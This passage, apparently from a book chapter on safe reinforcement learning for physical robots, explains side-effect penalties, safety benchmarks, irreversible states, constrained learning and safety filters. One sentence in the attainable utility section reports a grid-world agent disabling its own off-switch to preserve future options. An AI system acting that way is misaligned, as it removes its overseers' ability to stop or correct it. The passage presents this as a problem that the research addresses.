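Designers could add a penalty for broken glasses, another for puddles and another for scratched tables, but they would have to think of every kind of damage in advance. Some researchers have looked for a general penalty on change instead. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract from the task reward a term for how far the world has moved from a *baseline*, a state that serves as the standard of comparison:

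total reward = task reward − β × d(current state; baseline state)

The number β sets how heavily the robot is penalized for changing its surroundings. It should be low enough that the reward for making an omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking eggs, but high enough that a robot won't walk through a vase to save a few seconds.

The baseline could be the room as it was when the robot started. It could also be the room as it would be now if the robot had done nothing since the start, or if it had skipped only its latest action. Krakovna and colleagues tested all three in small grid worlds. In one, a vase is on a conveyor belt and will fall off the end and break, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off the belt. If the baseline assumes the agent did nothing from the start, the vase ends up broken in that baseline, so the rescued vase counts as a change for as long as it stays whole.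 Agents with this baseline typically took the vase off, collected the points and put it back on the belt.

The starting-state baseline avoids this, since the vase was whole at the start. But in another grid world, the belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. Eaten sushi can't be restored, so agents with the starting-state baseline removed the dish before the person could eat it. Agents that compared each action with doing nothing at that step behaved properly in both worlds.

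A spill is harder to handle. Suppose the cup carrier has put the cup in the sink but spilled water on the floor. It should wipe up the water and leave the cup in the sink. If the baseline is doing nothing from the start, the floor would be dry and the cup would still be on the table, so the robot can lower its penalty by wiping the floor, but also by returning the cup to the table. If the baseline is doing nothing at this step, the robot is penalized for the spill once, when it happens. After that, doing nothing would leave the water on the floor, so the penalty gives the robot no reason to wipe it up.

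| Baseline | Leaves the rescued vase safe | Lets the person eat | Gives a reason to wipe up the spill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Yes | No | Yes |
| Doing nothing from the start | No | Yes | Yes |
| Doing nothing at this step | Yes | Yes | No |

*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, a 2020 post by Krakovna (as Vika) on the forum LessWrong, gives a more alarming version. A self-driving car accelerates towards a pedestrian on a crossing. With the step-by-step baseline, the car incurs the penalty for the predicted collision when it accelerates. By the time it nears the crossing, it will hit the pedestrian if it does nothing, so braking counts as a change and the collision does not.

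The post proposes returning to the baseline in which the robot does nothing from the start, and relying on the task reward to protect the finished task. If the robot earns reward for every moment the cup is in the sink, and not just once on arrival, it loses more reward by taking the cup back than it saves in side-effect penalties. This is sensible, but robots in the fleets described earlier receive a single reward at the end of an attempt. For such cases, the post suggests restarting the baseline whenever the robot earns its reward. A puddle that is still there when the cup reaches the sink then becomes part of the new baseline, so the robot has a reason to wipe the floor before it finishes but not afterwards.

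### A box and a corner

The measure d has to separate serious changes from trivial ones. Krakovna and colleagues propose *relative reachability*, which counts how many states the robot can no longer get to, or can get to only more slowly. Let R(s; x) be γ^N, where N is the number of steps that the quickest route from state s to state x takes, or 0 if no route exists. Then, with b as the baseline,

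d(s; b) = the average over all states x of max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0).

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace states with goals. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, gives the robot a set of auxiliary rewards that have nothing to do with its task. Q_i(s, a) is the total discounted reward of kind i that it could still collect if it took action a now and then did its best. With ∅ for doing nothing,

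penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|,

new reward = task reward − λ × penalty(s, a) / Σ Q_i(s, ∅).

Both can be worked out by hand for a box that stands in the middle of the floor, in the robot's way. In one step, the robot can push the box into a corner, where it will stay stuck, or move it to a spot beside the corner. From that spot, the robot can move the box back to the middle or into the corner in one more step. Only the position of the box matters, and γ is 0.9. Each of the three positions has its own auxiliary reward, which gives 1 for every step the box is there.

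| | Do nothing | Move beside the corner | Push into the corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability of the middle | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Reachability of the spot beside the corner | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Reachability of the corner | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| **Relative reachability penalty** | **0** | **0.033** | **0.633** |
| Attainable reward for a box in the middle | 10 | 9.1 | 1 |
| Attainable reward for a box beside the corner | 8.1 | 9 | 0 |
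| Attainable reward for a box in the corner | 8.1 | 8.1 | 9 |
| **Attainable utility penalty, scaled** | **0** | **0.069** | **0.687** |

Relative reachability gives the corner a penalty of (1 + 0.9 + 0)/3, or 0.633. Attainable utility gives it (9 + 8.1 + 0.9)/26.2, or 0.687, where 26.2 is the sum of the "do nothing" column. Both penalties are far higher for the corner than for the spot beside it.

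If clearing the way earns 1 and λ is 0.67, Turner and colleagues' default, the robot nets 0.95 by moving the box beside the corner and 0.54 by pushing it into the corner, so it chooses the harmless move. But if the corner were the only option, the robot would still push the box there, because 0.54 is more than the 0 it gets for doing nothing. The penalty discourages harmful moves without ruling them out, and its effect depends on how λ is set. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a way to adjust λ during use, with a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. That would suit a robot that keeps learning, provided somebody records them.

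Half of the attainable utility penalty for the harmless move comes from an improvement, because the box is now closer to a place where the robot might someday need it. Turner and colleagues deliberately penalize gains as well as losses. In one of their grid worlds, the agent can disable its own off-switch, which increases what it can achieve later, and penalizing only losses didn't stop it from doing so. But penalizing gains would also discourage useful housework, since tidying a cluttered kitchen makes many later jobs easier and would count as a large change.

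In the grid-world tests, both measures kept the box out of the corner. Turner and colleagues needed as few as five randomly generated auxiliary rewards, which supports their claim that damage tends to interfere with many unrelated goals at once.

### From grid worlds to a kitchen

Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that exact relative reachability is impractical to compute for anything much larger than a grid world, because it compares every state with every other. Twenty objects that can each be in ten places have 10²⁰ arrangements, which gives 10⁴⁰ pairs to compare. Attainable utility preservation needs only one value estimate per auxiliary reward. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) also avoids an arbitrary list of states, by rewarding the agent for staying able to do tasks it may get later.

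A robot must still know what its actions will do, but it sees only part of the room. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that has to move a desk lamp whose cord has caught on the handle of a glass pitcher. The arm never touches the pitcher, but lifting the lamp drags the pitcher off the table. A robot with a heavy penalty for broken pitchers would do the same if it hadn't noticed the cord. The harm would disappear with perfect knowledge, so by Amodei and colleagues' test, a misspecified objective didn't cause it.

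Some evidence from a physical robot suggests that understanding the scene is the weak point. Tsai and colleagues cite 30 trials of a four-legged robot with a system called CORE, which infers from camera images where the robot should not go. The failed trials happened because CORE misinterpreted the situation or drew the boundary in the wrong place, not because it failed to enforce a correct boundary.

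A robot may not register damage in rooms where it has no task. In the discussion under Vika's post, Turner concedes that some effects are too distant from the agent to reduce its options, such as a vase breaking on the other side of the planet. If water drips through the floorboards into a cellar where the robot has no task, the robot loses nothing it can measure.

The water may also take days to cause harm. To catch delayed effects, both methods compare what would follow if the robot did nothing from now on with what would follow if it hadn't acted. Turner and colleagues' planning agents looked ahead to the ninth time step. Krakovna and colleagues' formula has no cut-off but discounts later steps. With the discount that Wang and colleagues used for their fleet, 0.9999 per step at 30 steps a second, damage that appears an hour later would count for about 0.002% of its size.

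"Doing nothing" is hard to define for a machine that is carrying a load. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road. The car would crash if the driver did nothing, so a penalty measured against doing nothing would not count coffee spilled in the car. Robot arms have a milder form of the problem. In an experiment that Tsai and colleagues cite, an arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds, tilted the water by 22.3 degrees and spilled it. When the controller accounted for the liquid's movement, stopping took 0.87 seconds and the tilt was 5.3 degrees. A penalty that treats an abrupt stop as the harmless alternative would not count the spill.

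Small changes that add up are probably the biggest gap in side-effect penalties for a robot that learns over months. Suppose a tabletop goes from new to ruined in 100 uses. If the robot distinguishes 101 levels of wear, each use makes one more level permanently unreachable, and relative reachability without discounting gives a penalty of about 0.01 each time. If its camera can distinguish only "fine" and "ruined", the first 99 uses carry no penalty and the hundredth carries a penalty of 0.5. The robot also uses the state of the room at the start of each job as its baseline, so today's baseline includes yesterday's scratches.

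*Anticipatory Planning* (2023) shows such side effects building up in a simulated world of blocks. A robot that plans only for its current task moves a block out of the way into the blue region, then has to move it again because the next task needs that region. A planner that also estimates the work required for future tasks puts the block somewhere neutral the first time, which takes slightly more work. These tests ran for ten tasks in a row, and every block could be moved back. Months in a home would involve thousands of tasks, and some of the changes would be permanent.

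Some of the relevant history isn't visible. In another thought experiment from Tsai and colleagues, a robot wipes up paint with a dark cloth, someone interrupts it while it is rinsing the cloth, and later it has to wipe a pale chair. The folded cloth looks the same whether or not it still holds paint. Tsai and colleagues propose that the robot keep a record for that particular cloth and lift the restriction on using it only when there is evidence that it is clean, not because "rinse" is ticked off on a task list. They haven't built or tested this.

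### Asking people what they mind

Formal measures of side effects count a lost option as a loss regardless of who cares about it. A resident may not mind a dent in the rubbish bin but may mind a dent in the piano very much. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) have the robot learn a separate penalty for side effects from people and add it to the task reward.

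In one test, breaking a vase on carpet is a mild side effect with a penalty of 5, and breaking one on a hard floor is a severe side effect with a penalty of 10. The robot starts by assuming that none of its actions cause harm. It groups situations by features such as "vase" and "carpet", and asks a person most often about the groups where earlier answers showed its predictions were wrong. It can ask for a yes or no, a rating of severity, a ranking of two actions, a demonstration or a correction, or it can follow the person's gaze. It chooses among these formats based on how much it has learned from each one, how much effort it requires from the person, and how likely the person is to answer.

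Across four simulated domains, this did as well as or better than other ways of choosing questions. Corrections reduced side effects with the least feedback, but they need constant supervision. Avoiding harm raised the robot's average travel cost from 36.1 to 49.2 in a simulated city where it could damage grass, and its cost in a box-pushing task from 39.8 to 46.2. Anand and Saisubramanian consider the effect on the task modest. The increase of about a third in the city seems substantial, but a robot that knew the true penalties had an even higher cost there (51.4), so most of the increase comes from sparing the grass.

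The answers came from a computer model of a person in three of the domains and from recorded game play in the fourth. The method assumes that feedback is immediate and correct, and it defines side effects as immediate, which excludes the slow damage that people are most likely to miss. It also relies on a list of features supplied by the designers. A robot with "carpet" on its list can learn that carpets matter, but if nobody has listed "cord", it cannot learn about the pitcher from any number of answers about vases.

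Two studies from October 2026 involved human participants. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, 12 people corrected a simulated robot arm over a series of trials, and a system called FLEX used language to help work out which features of the scene each correction was about. By the end, FLEX had learned what the participants wanted. The comparison methods got worse over the trials because they kept adding features unrelated to the corrections, which is worrying for a robot that will receive corrections for years. The arm was simulated because some of the comparison methods made it move erratically. The team then used the participants' corrections to train on demonstrations recorded with a physical arm.

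*A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared feedback that people volunteered with feedback that the system requested. People volunteered feedback less often, but it was more informative and more sensitive to safety violations. The wording of the system's question may not have prompted people to object when the robot came too close. If the result holds in homes, a robot that learns about side effects mainly by asking should also make it easy for residents to interrupt with a complaint.

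### Counting violations in simulated kitchens

Most tests of robot policies report only success, but since 2025 several benchmarks have measured safety too. According to *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), IS-Bench checks a robot's plans and its calls to ready-made skills, Safety-CHORES keeps a running penalty score for unsafe events, and SafeLIBERO checks the robot's actual movements for unsafe states.

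SafeManip checks a robot's movements against rules about the order of events. A grasp must stay stable until the robot lets go, a released object must come to rest, and a gripper that has touched raw food must be sanitised before it touches a clean bowl. A monitor checks ten such rules, in eight categories, throughout each attempt and records every breach, including repeats. Huang and colleagues then divide the number of breaches by the number of times a rule applied, because a robot that barely moves has few chances to break one.

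Five pretrained policies attempted 50 tasks in the RoboCasa365 simulated kitchens, and seven attempted 40 tabletop tasks in LIBERO, a simpler simulator, with 50 attempts per task. Depending on the policy, 29% to 42% of kitchen attempts and 3% to 27% of tabletop attempts broke at least one rule. In the kitchens, breaches rose with task length, from about 3 per 100 occasions in the shortest tasks to 7.5 in the longest.

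Successful attempts were safer than failed ones overall, but they still included breaches. In plating and serving, successful attempts had about 10 breaches per 100 occasions, compared with 6 for all attempts together. Rewarding success alone would reinforce those breaches too.

Huang and colleagues also stress that more capable policies are not necessarily safer. On the tabletop, the more capable policies were much safer (a correlation of −0.99 between success and breaches). In the kitchens the correlation was +0.66, but with only five policies, that could easily be chance. The kitchen data show only that success rates are a poor guide to safety there, not that better policies are more dangerous.

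Telling the robot to be careful did little to reduce rule violations. In a separate set of kitchens, one policy succeeded in 43.9% of attempts and broke a rule in 71.8%. A short instruction to put safety first cut success to 26.4% and violations to 69.4%. With a long list of precautions, success fell to 6.9% and violations only to 65.1%. The policy had learned from task instructions without such warnings, so the longer text may mostly have interfered with its ability to do the task.

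These policies are fixed and run in simulators that report the exact position of every object and every contact. On a physical robot, the monitor would have to estimate these from cameras and touch sensors, and Huang and colleagues say nobody has yet measured how much less accurate it would be. They suggest using the breaches as a training penalty. A robot learning in a real kitchen would then have a second learned model to exploit, with the same weaknesses as the reward models in the previous section.

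### When the robot fails halfway

Huang and colleagues found 1.7 to 7 times as many breaches per occasion in failed attempts as in successful ones. A success-or-failure reward does not count these breaches, so dropping a towel and dropping a pan of boiling water both score 0.

A robot's response to an error can matter more than the error itself. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a self-driving taxi in San Francisco that misread its situation and began to pull over when it should have stayed still, dragging a pedestrian along the street. Its operator paid a settlement of several million dollars.

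Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues (2026), in *Failing Gracefully*, take it for granted that some failures will happen without warning, and plan movements so that they do less harm. They divide the robot into its body, the object it carries and that object's contents, since a cup can crack a screen and the coffee in it can scald someone. The planner looks for the path with the lowest total of

movement cost + w × Σ (probability of harm, given a failure here × severity)

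over every step, every part of the robot and every object or person nearby. The likelihood of a failure doesn't enter the formula. To estimate the probability of harm, the method looks down from above and measures how much of the carried object's outline overlaps with that of something below it.

Nguyen and colleagues tested this in FailBench, their simulator, which can shut down joints, loosen grippers or corrupt sensor readings mid-movement. They tested only dropped objects. An arm carried a block across a table along one of four paths. They assigned some objects on the table a severity of 10 and others a severity of 2, and ran each path 60 times with a 25% chance of a drop.

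| Path | Movement cost | Predicted harm | Total cost (w = 1) | Harm in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.567 | 0.347 | 1.914 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 1.280 | 0.430 | 1.710 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 1.359 | 0.363 | 1.722 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 1.958 | 0.236 | 2.194 | 0.27 |

The predictions agree with the simulation for paths 3 and 4, though Nguyen and colleagues conclude that they agree generally. The planner would choose path 2, which has the lowest total cost, but path 2 did 14 times as much harm as path 3 and its total cost was only 0.012 lower. The prediction for path 1 was also about ten times too low. Each path had only about 15 drops, so chance may explain part of the gap. Another likely reason is that the overlap method assumes objects fall straight down and stay there, while real ones bounce and roll.

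The choice of w matters as much here as the choice of λ did for the box. With the same predictions, the planner would choose path 3 for any w between about 1.2 and 4.7. The method provides no way to determine the right value, and it also requires knowing in advance what every object is and how badly a falling load would damage it. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a vision-language model could estimate severity from camera images, though an image may not show whether the water in a cup is hot.

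## Harm done while exploring, where nothing resets itself

Designers can give Nguyen and colleagues' planner some of the knowledge about harm it needs, but a robot that keeps learning also finds things out by trying them. In *Physical AI*, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) list lasting consequences among the main difficulties of physical tasks, because a failed attempt may damage an object or leave the robot unable to continue.

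### Why a correct reward does not prevent the harm

Suppose the cup carrier's reward is perfect and subtracts exactly the right amount for every breakage. The robot meets a thin wine glass for the first time and grips it with the force that works for mugs. The glass breaks, and the reward drops by the right amount, but too late. The general argument has four premises:

1. The robot does not know in advance how harmful each available action is.
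2. It can find out only by taking that action or a similar one.
3. It has to take some actions whose results are uncertain, or it will stop improving.
4. Some harm cannot be undone.

If these hold, a robot that keeps improving will sometimes do lasting harm, however well its designers wrote the reward. By Amodei and colleagues' test, such harm does not come from a faulty objective.

A bigger penalty would not prevent the first broken glass either. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that an agent that loses 100 points for a collision may still collide if its value estimates are poor in unfamiliar situations.

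Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) note in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that most learning algorithms with formal guarantees assume every mistake is recoverable and try more or less everything. They call avoiding catastrophe "hopeless" for an agent that can learn only by trying, since any untried action could be wonderful or disastrous.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study an agent that is guaranteed to end up behaving optimally in any environment that a computer program could describe. Such an agent can never rule out that an action it has given up on would lead to something better, so it has to keep trying everything. The paper proves that if the agent cannot get near-perfect reward forever, it is certain either to destroy itself eventually or to end up where it no longer can,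 which the paper calls being incapacitated. The usual definition of optimality doesn't count this as a failure, because it only requires the agent to do the best it can from its current situation, even if it is trapped there.

No company needs a robot that is optimal in every conceivable world, so the theorem has limited practical relevance. A robot that carries cups can stop looking for a better grip once it has a decent one. But it then misses some of the improvement that was the reason for letting it learn on the job.

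### How small risks add up

Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of causing harm, and 16 robots, as many as in Wang and colleagues' fleet, make 60 attempts each per day. That is 960 attempts. If they are independent, the chance of at least one harmful event that day is

1 − 0.999⁹⁶⁰ ≈ 62%.

Over a week, the chance is 99.9%. To keep it below 1% for a year, the risk per attempt would have to be about 1 in 35 million.

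Learning should lower the risk per attempt, but the total risk can still grow. Suppose the risk on the fleet's nth attempt is 1/(1000 + n), so it starts at about 0.1% and falls with experience. The chance that the first N attempts are all harmless is then 1000/(1000 + N). After one day, the fleet has a 49% chance of having done harm. After 30 days the chance is 97%, although the risk per attempt has fallen to about 1 in 30,000.

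This fleet would meet the standard guarantees for learning algorithms, which require only that the average loss per attempt goes to zero. Plaut and colleagues instead multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step to get an overall chance, and require the learner's overall chance to approach that of a competent supervisor.

Attempts by robots in a fleet are also not fully independent, because the robots share a policy. If a new version grips too hard, sixteen robots can each break a glass before anyone sends out a correction. For the same average risk, harm then happens on fewer days, but there is more of it on each of those days.

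### What could take the place of a trial

The second premise is the weakest of the four, since people rarely learn that a socket is dangerous by putting a mop in it.

Engineers usually know how a robot's joints move and where the table is. AIhub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021), an article by the developers of a method called ATACOM, describes how to use this knowledge to limit the actions a robot can choose. If an arm has to keep its mallet on an air-hockey table, the learner can choose only movements along the surface, so even random exploration does not push the mallet through the table. In simulated air hockey, the robots learned quickly and broke the constraints only slightly. These small violations occurred because a digital controller acts in small steps and drifts off the surface between corrections. The method also needs a formula for every constraint, which is not available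 in places like a kitchen, where each glass would need one.

Robots can also fail in simulation first. The system in *Recova* (2026) builds a digital copy of the scene, where a software agent works out why attempts fail and tests ways to recover. Training on physical attempts and human demonstrations then raised average success from 23.8% to 77.5%, and recovery skills raised it to 87.5%. On one task, the rate of human intervention fell from 87.5% to zero over four rounds. This is good evidence that simulation can save many physical trials. But average success started low and the robots needed a lot of help early on, so the simulated practice probably left a lot to learn on the physical robots.

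Demonstrations can include failures too. In *Failure-Aware RL*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) had people remotely control a robot arm to demonstrate likely failures, such as pushing an object into a wall. The object stood in for a fragile one, so the robot could learn about breakage without breaking anything.

Formulas, simulators and staged failures work for harms that somebody has foreseen. They would not help with a lamp cord caught on a pitcher if nobody had thought of cords. The robot would then have to notice that the situation is unfamiliar and ask someone.

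Plaut and colleagues study a learner that can ask a *mentor* what to do at any time. They prove that in general, a learner either keeps asking at a steady rate forever or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. But if the mentor's way of acting is simple enough for an ordinary algorithm to learn in a setting where mistakes are harmless, the learner can ask less and less often while its extra chance of catastrophe compared with the mentor's goes to zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends this result to learners that also have to earn a high reward.

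Both results rest on what Plaut and colleagues call local generalisation. If μ(x, a) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe when taking action a in situation x, and m(x) is what the mentor would do there, then for any other situation x′

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance between x and x′,

where L is a constant. In other words, what the mentor did in a similar situation is nearly as safe here. That is reasonable for two mugs of slightly different sizes. It fails if two kitchens count as similar when only one of them has a cord around the pitcher.

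### States with no way back

An *irreversible state* is one that the robot cannot undo without help. For example, if a mug rolls out of reach under the fridge, learning stops until somebody fetches it. Researchers have tried to reduce how often this happens and how closely people have to watch for it.

Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, train two policies together. A forward policy attempts the task, and a reset policy brings the robot and the scene back to the start. If the reset policy earns 1 for getting back and 0 otherwise, its value estimate Q_reset(s, a) is roughly the probability that the robot could still get back after taking action a in state s. Whenever

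Q_reset(s, a) < Q_min,

the robot skips the action and the reset policy takes over, which is called an *early abort*. As the reset policy improves, more actions pass the check and the robot can range further. If resetting fails a set number of times in a row, the robot calls a person.

The threshold Q_min sets how cautious the robot is. In a small grid world, raising it from 0 to 0.4 cut the number of manual resets by 78% without slowing learning. But Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the robot cannot learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has been in that state, or a similar one, and needed a manual reset.

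In *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022), the robot decides when to ask a person for help. A classifier estimates the probability that the current state is reversible, and the robot asks when this falls below 0.5. The person resets the scene and labels the states the robot has passed through as reversible or irreversible. Every state after the first irreversible one is irreversible too, so the person can judge the midpoint of the recording, then the midpoint of whichever half contains the change, and so on. Labelling 25,000 steps this way takes about 15 answers. Training then gives irreversible states a lower reward than anything the task offers.

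In one test, the simulated robot moved at random after the classifier had labelled it stuck, which improved learning by supplying more examples of stuck states. A real arm that did this next to a broken glass could cause further damage. The classifier can also fail to detect a kind of trap that was not in its training data, and the robot then continues without asking for help.

Li and colleagues try to prevent failures that would require a person to intervene. Before the robot starts practising, they use the demonstrations and the staged failures to train a *world model*, a network that predicts the results of an action. During practice, the model predicts the chance of failure at each of the next few steps, and the system adds these chances up, giving later steps less weight. If the sum exceeds a limit, the robot takes an action from a separate recovery policy instead of the planned one.

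*UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar takeover for a different purpose. When the robot has stopped making progress, the system steers it towards a promising situation from an earlier attempt.

| Method | Test | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eysenbach and colleagues | Simulated arm pushing a puck | Reset after every attempt | Half as many manual resets |
| Eysenbach and colleagues | Simulated runner on a cliff | Reset after every attempt | About a tenth as many |
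| Xie and colleagues | Simulated mug and peg tasks | Earlier methods for learning without resets | 80 and 124 resets, up to 15 times fewer |
| Li and colleagues | Four simulated tasks | Same training without failure prediction | 43.6% fewer failed attempts |
| Li and colleagues | Real arm, three tasks, 50 attempts each | Same training without failure prediction | 73.1% fewer failures |
| Deng and colleagues | Real arm, five tasks | Learning with human corrections | Human control in 14.6% of steps instead of 34.3% |

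The reduction in failures is large, but many still occur. In Li and colleagues' simulations, the arm still failed in 879 to 3,393 attempts per task over a million steps. Their real-robot figure counts moments of failure, not separate accidents, so one long failure can add more to the count than several short ones. Staging the demonstrations took 30 to 60 minutes of human effort per task. The predictor and the recovery policy also stay fixed while the task policy changes, so a robot that learned for months could reach situations very different from the failures people had staged.

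A robot that needs fewer resets doesn't necessarily do less harm. Pushing a block out of reach is harmless even if the robot can't undo it, while an arm that hits someone can easily return to its starting position. Eysenbach and colleagues note that their method treats a broken wine glass and a lost block as equally bad. They also point out that a real robot has to judge from noisy sensors whether it has restored the scene, and a cup with a hairline crack may look restored. Measures of side effects are meant to capture that kind of difference, but they have the difficulties described earlier.

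### Limits on expected cost

*Constrained reinforcement learning* keeps harm apart from reward. Each action has a reward r and a separate safety cost c. In the version given by *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the learner looks for the policy that

maximises the expected total of γᵗr, subject to: expected total of c ≤ B,

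where B is a budget for each attempt. A common way to train such a policy is to maximise reward minus λ times cost. The training program raises λ when the measured cost is over budget and lowers it when there is room to spare. This spares designers from guessing the right size of penalty. But λ rises only after the robot has incurred the costs, so the policy may meet the limit at the end of training and exceed it along the way.

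A policy that meets the limit can still do rare harm, because the limit applies to an average. If a harmful event counts as 1 and the limit B is 0.001, the fleet with a 62% chance of harm each day is within the limit. If a light bump counts as 1 and a serious injury as 1,000, a limit of 1 allows either a light bump on every attempt or a serious injury on one attempt in a thousand.

One fix is to limit the probability of leaving the safe states at any point during an attempt. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which reports tests on humanoid and flying robots, shows how to do this with an ordinary cost limit. Each unsafe step adds 1 to the total cost, and δ/(T + 1) is subtracted at each of the T + 1 steps. If the expected total is at most zero, the expected number of unsafe steps is at most δ, so the probability of any unsafe step is also at most δ. This is exact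 without discounting. The rule is stricter than necessary. A policy that leaves the safe states in one attempt out of 2,000 but then stays outside for 100 steps has an expected 0.05 unsafe steps per attempt, so it would fail a limit of δ = 0.001 even though its probability of leaving is half of δ.

The runtime method in *From Cumulative Constraints* checks actions one at a time, with a limit that depends on how much of the budget and the attempt is left. To use it, the robot must know an action's cost before taking it, and it doesn't know the cost of handling an unfamiliar glass. Stronger theoretical guarantees also have demanding conditions. Plaut and colleagues cite two algorithms that are guaranteed to satisfy constraints they do not initially know. Both assume that the learner starts with a policy known to be safe by some margin, observes the safety costs, and periodically returns to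 a starting state. A kitchen robot might meet the first condition, but it would not meet the last, because nobody restores the kitchen to its starting state.

These methods may also work poorly for pretrained robots. Li and colleagues started their own method and three standard constrained methods from the same pretrained policy. On one pushing task, the standard methods ended with average returns between 95 and 421, compared with 4,594 for theirs. Li and colleagues suggest that the constrained methods pull the policy away from what it learned in pretraining.

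### Filters that override the learner

A *safety filter* is a separate mechanism that blocks or alters dangerous actions before the robot carries them out. *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024) lists three ways to build one, based on reachable states, barrier functions or prediction, and describes only limited use of these filters in walking robots.

For example, suppose a wheeled robot is heading for a wall d metres away at v metres per second, and can brake at up to b metres per second squared. It needs v²/(2b) metres to stop. At 1 metre per second with b = 2, that is 0.25 metres.

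A filter based on reachable states works backwards from the collision. It marks every combination of speed and distance from which even full braking could not prevent a collision, and the remaining combinations form the safe set. The learner can take any action inside this set, and the filter brakes at the boundary, 0.25 metres from the wall.

A barrier function makes the intervention gradual. Let

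h = d − v²/(2b),

which is the distance to spare. The filter requires that h never shrink faster than αh per second, where α is a positive constant. For this robot, the rule works out as

acceleration ≤ b × (αh/v − 1).

With α = 1 and a speed of 1 metre per second, the robot may not speed up once it is 1.25 metres from the wall. At 0.75 metres it has to brake at 1 metre per second squared, and at 0.25 metres it has to brake fully. The learner can still choose any action that obeys the rule.

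A predictive filter simulates the proposed action followed by a backup manoeuvre, such as braking, and allows the action only if the simulated robot ends up safe.

All this depends on the value of b. If a wet floor or worn wheels mean the robot can brake at only 1 metre per second squared, it needs 0.5 metres to stop, and a filter that starts braking 0.25 metres from the wall lets it hit the wall. The filter also needs an accurate value of d. If the camera overestimates the distance by 20 centimetres, most of the stopping distance is gone.

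Rai, Meier and Shih (2020), in *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics*, note that engineers often compute safe sets in advance, because the computation is slow, and assume they know exactly how the robot moves. Their method starts with a cautious set and revises it as the robot gathers data about its movement. This suits a robot that keeps learning, but the first set must still be cautious enough.

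People are harder to model than walls. The ATACOM paper acknowledges that its method ensures safety only from one step to the next, and compares the problem to prey that avoids each predator in a group but still gets trapped. Two people in a narrow kitchen could unintentionally trap a robot in the same way.

### Recovery policies on real robots

For a robot whose movement is too complicated for a formula, engineers can train the backup instead. *Recovery RL* (2020) adds a critic that learns the risk of breaking a constraint:

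risk now = c + (1 − c) × γ × expected risk at the next step,

where c is 1 if the robot is breaking the constraint and 0 otherwise. When the estimated risk of an action is too high, a recovery policy chooses another. The method balanced safety and performance better than five earlier ones in six simulated settings and one obstacle-avoidance task on a physical robot, but it has no formal guarantee. Li and colleagues' few-step prediction improved on this critic. In their simulated football task, the arm failed in 879 attempts with the prediction and 1,687 with the critic.

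Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, tested a recovery policy on a four-legged robot that was learning gaits and balancing on two legs. The recovery policy took over when the learning policy was about to break a safety constraint, and handed control back once it predicted no further violation. In simulation, the robot fell 48.6% less often than with other methods. The physical robot fell fewer than five times in 115 minutes. That rate is good for a robot that is learning to balance on two legs, but it would be far too high for one that carries hot drinks.

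The most demanding of these tests used CogRun, a system described in *Cognitively-Grounded On-Device Runtime Learning for Ground Robots in Unknown Physical Environments* (Cai, Mao and Lebiere, 2026). A four-legged robot learned to cross about 30 metres of forest with trees, hollows and holes hidden under leaves, using only its onboard computer. The robot is in its safe set when the nearest obstacle is at least 1.2 metres away and its body is between 15 and 45 centimetres high. The learner controls the robot inside this set. When the robot leaves the set, a controller that does not learn takes over until the robot is back inside.

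The learner also trains on what this fallback controller does. It stores the fallback's actions separately, practises on a mixture of both kinds of experience, and loses reward whenever the fallback has to step in. As the robot nears the edge of the safe set, CogRun blends in more of the remembered fallback actions:

action = (1 − η) × learner's own choice + η × remembered fallback action,

where η rises from 0 to 1.

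In a test on a stony forest path, a robot using CogRun completed 19 of 20 trips and had no falls or collisions. Three earlier systems had six or seven falls and two to four collisions each. Those systems also back up the learner with a safety controller, so having one was clearly not enough by itself. No falls in 20 trips is still compatible with a true fall rate of up to about 14%, although chance is unlikely to explain CogRun's lead over the others.

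CogRun's one incomplete trip ended in a *dead zone*, a place the robot can walk into but whose terrain it can't handle. Neither condition of the safe set rules out such a place, because the robot can be far from every tree and standing at the right height just before it steps in. The protection also depends on correct estimates of height and distance, and on a fallback that can bring the robot back from just outside the set's boundary. A hole hidden under leaves could make the estimates wrong and leave the fallback unable to recover the robot.

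### A home robot with marked places to learn

Nguyen and Kemp (2012) used a simpler protection with an older home robot, limiting it to a few kinds of behaviour in parts of the home that users had designated as safe for learning. In *Autonomously Learning to Visually Detect Where Manipulation Will Succeed*, they let the robot, a two-armed PR2, teach itself to work light switches and drawers, mostly in a test house at the Georgia Institute of Technology. A person pointed at a switch or drawer with a green laser, and the robot practised around that spot. Its arm yielded when it met resistance, and it used touch to decide when to stop.

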